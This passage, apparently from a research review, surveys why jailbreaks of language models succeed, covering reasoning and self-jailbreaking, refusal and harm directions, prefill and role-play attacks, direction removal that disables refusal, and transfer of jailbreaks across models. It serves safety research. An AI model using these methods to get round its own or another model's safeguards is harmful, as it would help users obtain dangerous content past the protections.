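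New training may both weaken refusal and create a kind of reasoning that safety data never covered. A useful control would train the same model on the same number of harmless examples without step-by-step reasoning. If refusal fell just as far, the reasoning would not explain the drop. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which preventing reasoning models from thinking made them substantially safer, so the reasoning probably contributes.

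Greater mathematical ability was not enough to cause the problem, because the retrained model kept that ability and refused harmful requests. But the retraining may also make a model refuse harmless requests. The 50 examples came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested another model trained on STAR-1 and found that it refused 36.4 percent of harmless requests, up from 1.6 percent before that training.

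### More time to think

Researchers can change how much some models reason without retraining them, by switching thinking on or off. Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, tried four jailbreak methods on nine models and found that thinking usually made them easier to jailbreak. On Qwen3-8B, the most effective method succeeded 22.9 percent of the time without thinking and 40.2 percent with it. There were exceptions, such as one method that succeeded less often on a smaller Qwen3 model with thinking on. The models often noted that a request was illegal and answered anyway, sometimes on the grounds that the answer was educational. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In its tests, Qwen3-8B was safe in 52.0 percent of cases with thinking and 75.6 percent without it.

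Two features of Yang's study may exaggerate the effect. The DeepSeek models distilled from R1 can't run without thinking, so Yang compared them with different models, which mixes the effect of thinking with the effect of training. The text scored for harmfulness also seems to have included the thinking, which can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal.

OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) had reported the opposite. When o1-preview and o1-mini used more computation on each answer, attack success fell toward zero in many tests, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

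However, most of these tests had a clear rule and an obvious right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to change the answer. Results were mixed on harmful requests, because attackers often found wordings that left it unclear whether answering broke OpenAI's policy, and more thinking did not remove that ambiguity.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve open models with limits of 100 to 16,000 tokens of thinking and found the same division. At the lowest limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 35 percent of instructions planted in its input, and at the highest it ignored about 75 percent. Longer thinking made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of them at every limit. But if users could read the thinking, safety on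 these requests fell by 20 to 40 percent as the thinking grew longer, because it contained more harmful material.

More reasoning can help a model respond safely when the harm is hard to notice. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on harmful goals that it had to infer from information spread through a long text. The table shows how often it responded safely at three levels of reasoning effort, and why it failed when it didn't.

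| Effort | Safe response | Did not recognize the harm | Gave a warning but answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model usually failed because it missed the harm, as the simplest version of the hypothesis predicts. However, the failures were classified from the model's written reasoning, which may not show everything that affected its answer. The self-jailbreaking models usually recognized the harm but failed anyway.

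Training may explain why thinking helps some models and hurts others. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared four open models with thinking on and off, using both harmful and harmless requests. With thinking on, models from the Qwen, Olmo and Phi families tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while GPT-oss-20b tended to refuse both more. Thinking therefore changed each model's overall willingness to comply, but didn't make any of them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

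In these studies, thinking improves safety most in OpenAI's models. Zaremba and colleagues relied on o1 having learned OpenAI's policies in safety training, which it could then reason from. The models that Yong and Bach studied had learned to reason by training on mathematics, science and code. This difference may help explain the larger gain, but the developers, attacks and scoring also differ. *RAPO* (2026) reports that reasoning models devoted a smaller share of their thinking to safety as attacks grew more complex, and that the share was higher when they refused than when a jailbreak succeeded.

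Much of a model's thinking may also come too late to affect whether it refuses. Ri and colleagues could usually predict refusal from the model's activations at the first token of its thinking. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking, and 71 to 92 percent of the apparent reversals had no measurable effect on it. Some of the excuses in self-jailbreaking may therefore justify an outcome that was already set, although Yong and Bach's replacement experiment shows that they also change the model's internal state.

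Zaremba and colleagues suggest that thinking helps a model apply its rules to prompts unlike those in training. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that this works only if the parts of the attacked input are close enough to the training data. They tested three image-reading models with different amounts of adversarial training. An attacker altered an image to force the model to produce a hostile phrase, and the researchers added an instruction to ignore any text in the image.

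The instruction made the most heavily trained model much harder to attack, raising the attacker's loss (how far the attack was from working) from 12.4 to 21.1. It barely affected the moderately trained model, and the attack succeeded on the model with no such training. McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern when they increased computation at inference. They did not test refusal, but if refusal follows this pattern, more computation will extend good safety training to new prompts and do little for a model whose safety training was too narrow.

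## Measurements inside the model: is harm missed, or seen and not acted on?

Most of the tests so far infer from a model's replies whether it recognized a request as harmful. Anyone with the model's weights can check more directly by recording its activations as it processes the prompt. In some successful jailbreaks the model's internal representation of harm is weak, and in others it is strong but the model answers anyway.

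### Probes, directions and interventions

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (often thousands) that each layer updates. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. It learns a weight for each number and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts that were not in its training data, the vectors contain information about harm, though the model may not use it.

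Another way to find a pattern is to average the vectors for harmful prompts, average those for harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

The result, r, is a direction in the space of activations. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r would be the difference, (4, 0), and the first number in a new prompt's vector would show how strongly the pattern is present.

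To learn whether a pattern affects behavior, researchers change the vectors while the model runs. They can add r to a vector x, or remove the part of x that lies along r:

x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In the two-number example, removal turns (4, 3) into (0, 3). If the model then stops refusing, the pattern, or something that overlaps with it, contributes to refusal.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed directions at many layers and positions and kept the one that best controlled refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the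 grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers called it a refusal direction because of its effect but acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger, and the yoga reply suggests that it did, at least in part.

They also studied a jailbreak that adds an optimized, seemingly meaningless string to the request. On a small Qwen model, the string reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left it high. Attention heads move information between tokens. The heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the optimized string.

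A random string is presumably about as unlike safety-training data as an optimized one, so unfamiliar text alone did not defeat refusal here. But the experiment covered only one string on one model. The direction might also represent either harm or refusal, so the result doesn't show which of the two the attack disrupted.

### Separating harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by reading a model's activations at two positions. In a chat model's input, a few marker tokens usually follow the user's text and signal that the answer comes next. The researchers had noticed that models refused much less often without these markers, so they compared the activation vector at the last token of the user's text with the one at the last marker.

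The models' mistakes on plain requests were the most informative cases. When a model wrongly answered a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the user's text resembled its state for harmful requests it refused. At the last marker, it resembled the state for harmless requests it answered. The reverse was true when a model wrongly refused a harmless request. The state at the end of the user's text therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the state at the last marker whether the model will refuse.

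Computing a direction at each position gives a harm representation and a refusal representation. The refusal representation is a pattern that predicts refusal, and altering it changes how often the model refuses. The two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, where Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish them. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

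In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words that carry the meaning of refusal. The test is therefore better evidence about what the harm direction represents than about the refusal direction.

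In the jailbreaks Zhao and colleagues examined, the model's internal representation of refusal was generally weak, but its representation of harm often remained strong. On Qwen2, a detector based on the harm representation caught 75 percent of successful jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. Qwen2 therefore contained better information about the harm in these jailbreaks than a classifier built to detect it.

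*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that other jailbreaks do weaken the harm representation, though for most models the reduction was smaller when the researchers measured the harm direction another way.

### What safety fine-tuning adds

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language, which let them control exactly what safety training covered. Each input contained two operations and a string of symbols to apply them to. Whether an input counted as unsafe depended on the combination, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The models first learned to carry out the operations. Safety fine-tuning then taught them to answer unsafe inputs with a special "null" token.

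The researchers recreated both proposed causes of jailbreaks. For mismatched generalization, they used new symbols for familiar operations. The models understood these symbols but had not seen them in safety training. For competing objectives, they combined a safe task with an unsafe one.

To see what safety fine-tuning had changed, they subtracted a layer's old weights from its new ones:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before).

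This change (ΔW) moved the vectors of unsafe inputs into a separate cluster and barely affected those of safe inputs. Increasing ΔW beyond its trained size made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance on safe inputs. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also had separate clusters for safe and unsafe instructions.

Successful jailbreaks of both kinds produced vectors so similar to those of safe inputs that ΔW barely affected them. The vectors were more similar for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often. In these models, then, safety fine-tuning added a small mechanism that responded only to certain inputs, as we would expect if safety training generalizes poorly.

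The experiment is weaker evidence about competing objectives. Jain and colleagues define the safety data so that the two operations in an input are either both safe or both unsafe. Inputs that mixed a safe operation with an unsafe one were therefore also unfamiliar, so either competing objectives or poor generalization could explain why these jailbreaks succeeded. The models also had no concept of harm before safety fine-tuning, because nothing in their earlier training distinguished safe inputs from unsafe ones. Language models can learn that concept in pretraining, so they could recognize an unsafe request that the mechanism added by fine-tuning misses.

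### Three attacks with three different patterns

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both representations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three successful attacks, using the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues.

A role-play attack left the harm representation strong but suppressed the refusal representation. The code-completion format from the CodeAttack study suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones. The third attack, in which another model repeatedly reworded the request, lowered the harm representation but left the refusal representation active.

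That last combination is puzzling because, if the refusal representation controls refusal, the models should have refused, but the jailbreaks succeeded. A single direction may not capture everything that determines whether a model refuses.

The researchers also measured the harm representation during the first 32 tokens of the answer. It was strong for role play and rewording, and moderate for the code format. They conclude that the models recognized harmful content while writing it, even when they had missed the harm in the prompt. But by that point the harmful text was part of the model's input, so the measurement doesn't show that the model had understood where the request was leading. The researchers also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find.

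If models register harm without refusing, training might strengthen the connection. HARC, the training method that gives the paper its name, tries to make both representations active on harmful prompts. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between the model's vectors and the two directions. For each harmful prompt, training reduces

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

which reaches zero only when both similarities are at least m. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any positive similarity. Similar terms cover the start of the answer. HARC also trains on written refusals and penalizes changes in how the model answers harmless prompts.

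The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The average covers the two attacks shown and two others, one based on persuasion and one on nested fiction. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model and training | Rewording | Code format | Average attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 10.9% |
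| With refusal training | 4.7% | 45.5% | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| With HARC | 6.0% | 29.0% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 74.8% | 41.7% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| With refusal training | 15.7% | 50.5% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| With HARC | 14.0% | 34.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC reduced average attack success by nearly four-fifths on both models, but it was much less effective against the code format. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC amplifies an existing harm signal, and that code-format prompts produced almost no such signal. Ordinary refusal training made the code attack more successful. Both results suggest that models fail to recognize harm in this format and that training on other formats does little to help. However, HARC reduced the code attack's success from 68.8 to 24.2 percent on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the problem may be easier to fix in larger models.

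HARC's success doesn't prove that the other jailbreaks worked by breaking the connection between harm and refusal. Its formula has a separate term for each representation, so training could also have improved the model's recognition of harm. Rewording had weakened the harm representation, and it became much less effective after HARC training. Ordinary refusal training worked about as well against rewording. We also can't credit the lower over-refusal to the link between the representations, because ordinary refusal training lacked HARC's penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts.

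### Role play

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied role play in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both inside each of four role-play prompts. The models refused 41.0 to 99.4 percent of the harmful requests without role play, depending on the model and benchmark, and at most 10.4 percent with it, averaged across the four prompts.

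The researchers measured the average difference between harmful and harmless requests without role play (r) and with it (δ). They then calculated how much of the original difference remained:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r).

A value of 1 means role play left the difference as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remained along that direction.

Under role play, three models still refused some harmful requests but stopped refusing others, so the researchers could compare the two groups. For the requests the models stopped refusing, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. For those they still refused, ρ was 0.26 to 0.30 where the answer begins. The distinction between harmful and harmless was therefore mostly intact when the models read the request but weak by the time they started to reply.

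We should expect some of this weakening whatever the cause. Activations just before the answer partly reflect what the model is about to do, so if it is about to answer both requests, their activations should look similar. The comparison is also flawed because, in all but one of the models, the plain requests came with a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. The exception, Gemma 2 9B, showed the same pattern, so the missing message probably isn't the explanation.

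Interventions provide stronger evidence. When the researchers added the lost difference back just before the answer, the refusal rate reached 100 percent at some settings. But they had calculated the difference from the same requests, so they treated this result as exploratory.

Their later tests used separate requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, they ran each harmful request with and without a fictional scenario, then copied the outputs of three attention heads from the run without the scenario into the run with it. The share of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points. Copying the outputs of random groups of heads didn't have a comparable effect. Those three heads therefore carried a large part of the scenario's influence after the model had read the whole prompt.

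Restoring refusal this way may not restore good judgment about what to refuse, because some of these interventions may make a model more likely to refuse anything. In a related intervention, the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between prompts with and without the scenario. Refusal of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

### Prefills

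Prefilling the start of a model's reply allows a cleaner comparison because it leaves the prompt unchanged. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested a short, agreeable prefill on four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The smallest model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100 to 3 percent. A linear probe still gave the harmful requests that were answered average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the model. Harmless requests averaged 0.055 in the smallest model.

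As Kwon points out, the prefill could not have changed these scores, because the probe reads the last token of the prompt and the model computes that token's vector without using anything that comes later. It did take an experiment to show that the models represented the harm strongly.

With a weaker, noncommittal prefill, one model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. The harm score predicted which ones it would refuse with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. The harm representation therefore seems to affect whether the model refuses when the prefill is weak, and to be overridden when the prefill pushes harder toward answering. The competing-objectives explanation predicts this pattern, but 70 requests is a small sample, and the requests also differed in topic and severity.

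On the same requests, no single direction predicted refusal with an AUC above 0.73, but a probe on the whole vector reached about 0.85. If refusal depends on several directions in larger models too, this could explain how a model in Chua and colleagues' test answered a reworded request while its refusal representation was active.

Kwon then looked for the source of the push by blocking the model's attention to the prefill while it wrote the first few tokens of its answer. The refusal rate rose from 3 to 24 percent, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51 to 18 percent. Blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the prefill later in the answer didn't help either, which fits other evidence that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens.

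The prefill might have worked by suppressing a safety mechanism or by giving the model a text to continue. To find out, Kwon repeated the experiment on a base model, which had no safety training and so no trained refusal to suppress. Blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, while the control left it at 64 percent. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, blocking reduced harmful content from 68 to 30 percent, while the control reduced it only to 66 percent.

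The base models thus kept producing harmful text because they continued the prefill as they would any other text, and Kwon concludes that the same process explains most of the prefill's effect in chat models. Safety training made some difference. When Kwon blocked attention to the prefill, the chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

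This is some of the best evidence for one half of the competing-objectives explanation, the model's tendency to continue text fluently, because it shows that tendency in models without any safety training.

The evidence is less clear in larger chat models. With the same prefill, Qwen2.5 7B still refused 24 percent of harmful requests, and blocking attention didn't reliably restore refusal. In a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, the prefill reduced refusal from 100 to 15 percent while the harm score stayed high, so at least the basic pattern extends beyond very small models.

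### Sorting jailbreaks by where they fail

These measurements suggest that a jailbreak can succeed in two ways. The model may not represent the request as harmful, or it may represent it as harmful but answer anyway.

| Attack | Harm representation in the prompt | Refusal representation | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code format | Weak | Weak | Recognition |
| Automated rewording | Weak | Active | Recognition, with refusal unexplained |
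| Persuasion | Often strong | Weak | Mostly action |
| Role play | Strong | Weak | Action |
| Prefill | Strong | Overridden early in the answer | Action |

Chen and colleagues' theorem about refusal-escape directions assumes that a model still detects harm under attack. By these measurements, the assumption is reasonable for role play but not for the code format.

However, whether harm appears to be missed or seen depends on the probe. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of an answer at once instead of writing it in order. They trained a linear classifier on plain harmful and harmless requests, averaging the model's internal vectors across the whole prompt. On one model, the rewording attack that Chua and colleagues tested succeeded every time without a defense, but only 1.7 percent of the time when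 the classifier blocked the requests it detected. The prompts therefore contained information about harm, even though Chua and colleagues had found a weak harm representation under this attack at a single position in other models.

The classifier also reduced the success rate of past-tense requests from 50.3 to 8.6 percent. Although it was trained on plain requests, what it learned about harm carried over to the past tense much better than the model's own refusals did. So a model could recognize a wide range of harmful requests but refuse only some of them. Recognition also had limits, since in a second model, an attack that hides the request inside another task still succeeded 88.9 percent of the time with the classifier in place.

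Probes can also generalize poorly. Kwon's probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests worded like its training examples, but 0.49 to unsafe requests from another set. Training on more varied examples made the probe more sensitive, but also raised its false alarm rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 12 to 64 percent. A low score on an unusual prompt may therefore mean that the probe failed to detect harm that the model did represent.

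A high probe score can also mislead. The probe may respond to alarming words, though Kwon's gave nearly identical scores to harmful requests with and without them. A model also needs some representation of harm just to summarize a crime report, so having one doesn't imply that the model values avoiding harm. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harm representation hardly changed, even though the models lost most of their tendency to refuse. The measurements therefore don't establish that "capabilities override values."

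### Could failed action still be poor generalization?

Role play and prefills are strong evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which jailbreaks work only because the model doesn't recognize the harm. But defenders of the hypothesis can reply that only refusal fails to generalize. In this subtler version, the model would still recognize the harm in a role-play prompt or halfway through an answer, but this would not trigger the refusal it learned in training.

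Several findings fit this reply. In Jain and colleagues' artificial models, safety fine-tuning added a mechanism that responded to only some unsafe inputs. Zhao and colleagues reversed refusal by fine-tuning, and the harm representation stayed nearly intact, which suggests that learning to recognize harm is partly separate from learning to act on it. They also found that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Safety training may therefore have to connect many representations of harm to the same response, and could easily miss some.

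The rival explanation is that the link between recognizing harm and refusing still works, but something stronger outweighs it. A strong harm representation with a weak refusal representation fits both explanations, so measuring more jailbreaks in the same way won't distinguish them.

Chowdhury and colleagues partly separated the effect of pressure from that of unfamiliarity by adding and removing parts of their role-play prompts. Averaged over four models, adding instructions about the task and the form of the answer to a fictional scenario raised the share of harmful answers by 53.7 percentage points, so the scenario alone must have produced harmful answers less than half the time. This suggests that pressure from instructions matters. But adding the scenario to the instructions also raised the share, by 38.4 points, so the instructions alone did not account for the whole effect.

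Under the odds formula, this could happen if the instructions raised the base odds of complying while the unfamiliar scenario weakened the learned preference for refusing. It could also happen if both parts added pressure, or if both made the prompt less familiar. A better control would replace the instructions with text that is equally long and equally unlike the safety data but doesn't push the model to comply. If harmful answers rose just as much, pressure could not explain the increase.

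## Do models with the same training fail on the same jailbreaks?

If gaps in the safety data determine which jailbreaks work, two models with the same safety data should fail on the same prompts, because a given prompt is the same distance from that data for both models. Few studies have measured this distance, but researchers can test the prediction without measuring it.

Testing this requires models that differ in one respect at a time, but commercial models differ in many. When the same jailbreak works on two of them, as one did across DeepSeek versions, the cause could be shared safety data, shared pretraining or a strong prompt.

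### 150 models and 3,212 jailbreaks

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, comes closest to the experiment we would want. The researchers started with 1-billion-parameter language models from DataDecide, a public collection, using three models for each of 25 pretraining datasets, or recipes. The three models for each recipe differ only in their random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

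The researchers gave all 75 models the same safety training as part of a standard post-training recipe. They ran this training twice from each original model, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 trained models. They then sampled 20 responses from each trained model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

Repeated sampling is necessary because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts. Even 20 responses give a rough estimate, so two identical models would not match perfectly. The researchers therefore used a corrected correlation:

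corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂).

Here r is the ordinary correlation between two models' failure rates across the prompts. Each ρ is one model's reliability, or how well its failure rates would correlate with those from 20 fresh responses. To estimate it, the researchers split a model's responses into two halves, correlated the two sets of rates to get h, and adjusted for the smaller samples with ρ = 2h/(1 + h). For example, one pair of models had an ordinary correlation of 0.933 and reliabilities of about 0.947, so the corrected correlation was 0.933/0.947, or 0.985.

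### Same data, different failures

The table compares pairs of models. All of them had the same safety data.

| What else the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over | Reversed leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A jailbreak counts as reliable if a model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. For cases where one attack template beats another by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model, the last column shows how often the order reverses on the second.

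A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the pretraining data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. In all 25 recipes, models from different pretraining runs on the same data differed more than models from a single run. The same was true of smaller models trained on one of the recipes.

Repeating a training run with the same seed doesn't reproduce the same failures. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same data, starting weights and order of examples. Tiny numerical differences appeared at the first step and grew during training. After safety training, the average correlation between models from the three runs was 0.844, compared with 0.814 between models trained on the same recipe with different seeds.

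So the strictest form of the prediction is wrong, because models can have identical training data and still fail on different jailbreaks. But 0.811 is a high correlation, and much of it comes from some attacks being stronger than others on nearly every model. The researchers checked this on 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. When they removed the average effect of each template and each request, the correlation between separate runs on the same data fell from 0.77 to 0.42. For models from the same run, it was still 0.95. The templates and requests that are hard to resist are therefore mostly the same across separate runs, but the combinations that work differ much more.

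Competing objectives could explain why the models fail on some of the same jailbreaks, since a template that pushes hard toward compliance should do so on any model. A gap in the shared safety data could also explain it.

The pretraining recipe mattered more for how often models failed than for which prompts they failed on. It accounted for 49 percent of the variance in average failure rates, while the particular run accounted for 32 percent and the order of the post-training examples for 19 percent. Corrected for the judge's errors, the recipes' average failure rates ranged from about 25 to 35 percent. Pretraining data can therefore affect vulnerability even when the safety data stays the same.

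The 49 percent figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 70 percent. With a different judge, the recipe's share was 23 percent and the run's was 49 percent. Because runs also differ by chance, a researcher who compared two recipes using one model from each would rank them wrongly 23 percent of the time.

### Changing the safety data instead

The main comparison is a poor test of the hypothesis because all 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety examples and differed only in their pretraining data. The correlation of 0.779 between models from different recipes may be high partly because they shared those examples.

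The researchers report a smaller test of the safety data in an appendix. They repeated the safety training of the three models from one recipe, replacing all 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets. The retrained models refused as many harmful prompts as before. The researchers had predicted that two models from the same pretraining run would still have a correlation above 0.811 after this change, but the correlation was 0.558.

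The next table shows corrected correlations separately for the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and the 1,212 HarmBench prompts, which combine requests with jailbreak templates.

| Models compared | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different runs, both with the original safety data | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Different runs, both with the replacement data | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.772 |
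| Same run, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different runs, different safety data | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Changing the safety data had a larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than changing the pretraining run. Almost all of this effect came from WildJailbreak, whose training set supplied 49,965 examples to the original safety data and none to the replacement data. On the HarmBench prompts, changing the run had a slightly larger effect than changing the safety data.

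This low correlation limits the paper's main claim, that which jailbreaks work on a model depends much more on its pretraining run than on its data. The claim holds for pretraining data, but the researchers restrict it to models with the same post-training, as they had decided in advance to do if the correlation was this low. The appendix test is more relevant to the hypothesis and favors it. Safety data had a large effect on which jailbreaks worked, mainly on prompts of a kind that only one of the two datasets covered.

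However, by the judge's count, the models trained on the replacement data failed to refuse only 25 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the original models. If only resemblance to the test prompts mattered, the original data should have protected the models better. WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, so the original models may have learned to answer some jailbreak-style prompts. The replacement data may also have made the models more likely to refuse in general.

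The study tested 25 pretraining datasets but only two safety datasets because it was designed to measure differences between pretraining runs, and those runs were already available from DataDecide. Pretraining one of these models took about 745 hours on one graphics processor, while post-training and testing it took about 32. Researchers could therefore use the computing time of one new pretraining run to post-train and test more than 20 copies of the same model, each on different safety data, which would test the hypothesis much more directly.

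### Chance where the data leaves room

Poor generalization can also explain why models with the same training fail on different jailbreaks. Several rules for refusing may fit the safety data equally well, and each training run may learn a different one. The models would have the same gaps in their safety data but fail on different prompts within those gaps.

Other language tasks show this pattern. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that copies of a model all scored above 99 percent on familiar examples, but their accuracy on unfamiliar ones ranged from close to 0 to over 90 percent in the most variable case. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared copies of BERT, an early language model, on examples chosen to defeat a common shortcut. Copies from the same pretraining run agreed on 88 percent of them, and copies from different runs on 82 percent. *Sometimes I am a Tree*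 (2024) links such disagreements to characteristics of the training data, so the data may determine how much copies differ by chance.

The hypothesis is still testable after this reply, because it predicts that separate runs should agree more on prompts that the safety data covers than on prompts it doesn't. Without that prediction, the reply could make the hypothesis untestable, since it seems to allow models with the same data to fail on either the same prompts or different ones.

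The results from identical training fit that prediction. Across all 25 recipes, separate runs on the same data had a correlation of 0.890 on plain harmful requests and 0.811 on jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak prompts, their correlation was 0.854 when the safety data included similar prompts and 0.778 when it didn't. On HarmBench prompts, changing the safety data made no difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison of safety datasets used just three pretraining runs and a correlation also depends on how much failure rates vary from prompt to prompt.

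The researchers traced part of the disagreement to the refusal representation. They measured how strongly each prompt activated the refusal direction in one model, then adjusted a second model to the same relative level. The second model's pattern of failures then matched the first's more closely, closing about half the gap to the near-perfect match between models from a single run. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike. So the runs differ in how strongly a given prompt triggers refusal. The experiment doesn't show whether they also differ in recognizing harm, because the harm direction in most of the models mainly tracked the last token of the prompt.

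Pretraining can also affect how well refusal survives later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made several copies of a partly trained model and continued pretraining each on different text, for about 1 percent as long as the training before it. All the copies then received identical fine-tuning, including safety examples, and refused about equally often.

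The difference appeared when Lu and colleagues trained the copies further on general preference data. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy whose earlier training had ended with ordinary web text, but by 24.0 points in the one whose training had ended with text about safety. The safety text reduced the drop only when it came last. The tests used plain requests, not jailbreaks, but they show that two models with the same safety data and the same initial refusal rate can differ in how much further training weakens their refusals.

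### Jailbreaks that transfer

Other research tests whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested optimized strings of text on 13 open models and found that the strings transferred inconsistently. Models trained for safety by preference optimization were extremely hard to jailbreak with such strings, even ones optimized for them, while models trained for safety by fine-tuning were highly vulnerable.

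Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for a way to predict when jailbreaks transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 adversarial inputs, and sampled 10 responses to each from 20 open models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They used the average score to measure how strong a jailbreak was on a given model, and the highest score to measure whether it could succeed at all.

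To compare the models' internal representations, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activation vectors were closest to it in a given model. They then calculated how far two models agreed about these neighbors:

similarity = neighbor pairs found in both models / neighbor pairs found in either.

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more strongly related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

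Similar models often come from the same developer, so shared safety data could explain this correlation. Angell and colleagues therefore also made models more similar through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The student and teacher came from different families, and the student was trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions but none of its responses to harmful ones. To preserve the student's safety training, they added 5,120 of the student's own earlier refusals to the training data.

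Distillation made the representations more similar in all three student–teacher pairs, with the largest gain from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more likely to work on the teacher, including both those in the existing collection and new attacks optimized on the student.

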